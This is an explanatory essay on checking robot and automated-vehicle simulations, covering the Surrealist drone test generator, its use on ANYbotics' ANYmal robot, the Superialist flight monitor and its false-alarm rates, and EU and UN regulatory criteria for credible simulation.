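The most direct way to check a simulation is to try to reproduce a real event from the field in it. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a tool that does this for drones. It starts with the log of a real flight, places obstacles in the simulator and flies a simulated drone past them. It then adjusts the obstacles until the simulated flight closely matches the real one.

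In a second stage, Surrealist makes the rebuilt flight harder by moving, resizing and turning the obstacles, and keeps the changes that bring the drone closer to a crash. Because it starts from a real flight, the dangerous cases it finds are more likely to be realistic than ones a programmer made up. It found previously unknown failures in the drones.

The simulated obstacles can be wrong even if the simulated path closely matches the real one, because different arrangements of obstacles can produce the same path. To recreate an encounter between several robots, testers would also need logs from every robot, recorded with synchronized clocks, and the makers would have to share those logs.

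*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tool for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. The study used only the tool's second stage and left rebuilding real runs for future work. Engineers at ANYbotics, which makes the robot, helped set up five starting scenarios, such as narrow corridors and cluttered rooms, and the tool searched for harder versions of them.

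In the resulting tests, one experimental navigation program reached its goal in 40.3 percent of runs and a newer one in 71.2 percent. The comparison favours the newer program, because the search had selected layouts difficult for the older one. Khatiri and colleagues also generated a set of tests against the newer program, which is a fairer way to find its weaknesses.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on five of its own navigation programs. Eight engineers said in a survey that it found faults manual testing had missed. The company made it a required check before each release, according to MazraehKhatiri. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, though the company keeps the detailed results confidential.

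All the obstacles in these tests stand still. If ANYmal gets too close to one, a safety function stops it, and the tool records a "safety-stop". This is a safe failure when the robot is alone with a pillar, but two robots that stop for each other in a corridor could deadlock. A joint test therefore has to continue after the robots stop and check whether they start moving again.

### Real parts, staged release and monitoring

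Developers can avoid modelling a part of the system by using the real part in the test. Hardware-in-the-loop tests do this for computers and sensors, and the mixed tests of drone boats do it for whole boats and their operators. Connecting two makers' real control computers is also the best way to find mismatches between their interfaces. But somebody still has to think of including each part, and the team that left the hospital's visitors out of its model would probably leave them out of a mixed test too.

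A staged release deals better with omissions, because the real site includes whatever the simulation left out. The hospital starts with one robot, compares its deliveries with those in the simulation, and adds more robots only after explaining the differences. This limits the harm from a bad prediction, but some failures occur only in large groups. In the earlier example of remote assistance, a queue formed only above 350 cars, so a company could expand from 80 cars to 160 and then 320 without seeing a long wait.

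The company could still have predicted the queue by measuring how busy the assistants were. With 80 cars in a blackout, about 16 of the 70 assistants would be busy at any moment, rising to 32 with 160 cars and 64 with 320. At each stage, the developers should therefore count failures and also compare the simulation with measurements of the quantities that lead to them, such as busy assistants, charger use or waiting time at the lifts.

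Monitoring continues this comparison once the robots are in regular service. MazraehKhatiri built Superialist, a monitor for drones that learns what control signals look like in normal flight and warns when they become unusual, for example because the drone keeps switching direction. Up to 89 percent of unsafe situations followed unusual navigation of this kind, and the monitor could warn of them up to 50 seconds ahead. At best, 96 percent of its detections of this switching were correct.

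That last figure could be much lower in everyday use. Suppose half the test flights involved indecision, the monitor caught 90 percent of them, and 96 percent of its warnings were correct. It would have given false warnings on just under 4 percent of the normal flights. At the same rates, if only 10 of 1,000 flights in service involved indecision, the monitor would catch nine and give about 37 false warnings. About four out of five warnings would be false, and the operators might begin to ignore them.

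Superialist also monitors one drone at a time. A group can get stuck while each member looks normal, so a fleet also needs a monitor for the whole group, such as Waymo's alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. When a monitor detects something new, developers can rebuild the event in simulation and add it to the tests for the next release. MazraehKhatiri intends Superialist and Surrealist to work together in this way.

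### How vehicle regulations judge a simulation

Authorities that accept simulation as evidence need a way to judge its credibility. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and has been in force since September 2022, lists five properties of a credible simulation. The questions in the last column apply these properties to joint tests and are not part of the regulation.

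| Property | What the manufacturer has to show | A question for a joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do and the risks of relying on it | Can it run 800 cars together with their remote assistants? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Does the tenth simulated car in a line brake as hard as the tenth real one? |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound | Does a repeated run give the same result? |
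| Usability | What training its users need and how the company manages its use | Who updates the models when another maker changes its software? |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the vehicle and the conditions of use | Does it include everything that could stop the whole fleet? |

Manufacturers have to document the simulation's assumptions and known limitations, and validate its results against physical tests. They also have to identify the inputs that affect the results most and estimate the remaining uncertainty, so they can leave a suitable safety margin. An assessor audits this evidence and can test the simulation directly.

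The UN rules take a similar approach. UN Regulation 157, which has applied to automated lane keeping since 2021, lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or public road. They must show that the simulation tool is valid for the situation and that its results correlate with physical tests. A draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general and set requirements for credible simulation and for monitoring in service. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for adoption that June.

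These rules work well against inaccurate models. If a manufacturer gets a car's braking distance wrong, the simulation won't match the track test. The rules are weaker against omitted systems. A track test with one car has no fleet, no queue for remote assistance and no blackout, so a simulation that lacks all three can match it perfectly. The requirement to document limitations lets the assessor question such omissions. A manufacturer that has to list its remote assistants among the systems it left out will also have to explain why a fleet test can do without them.
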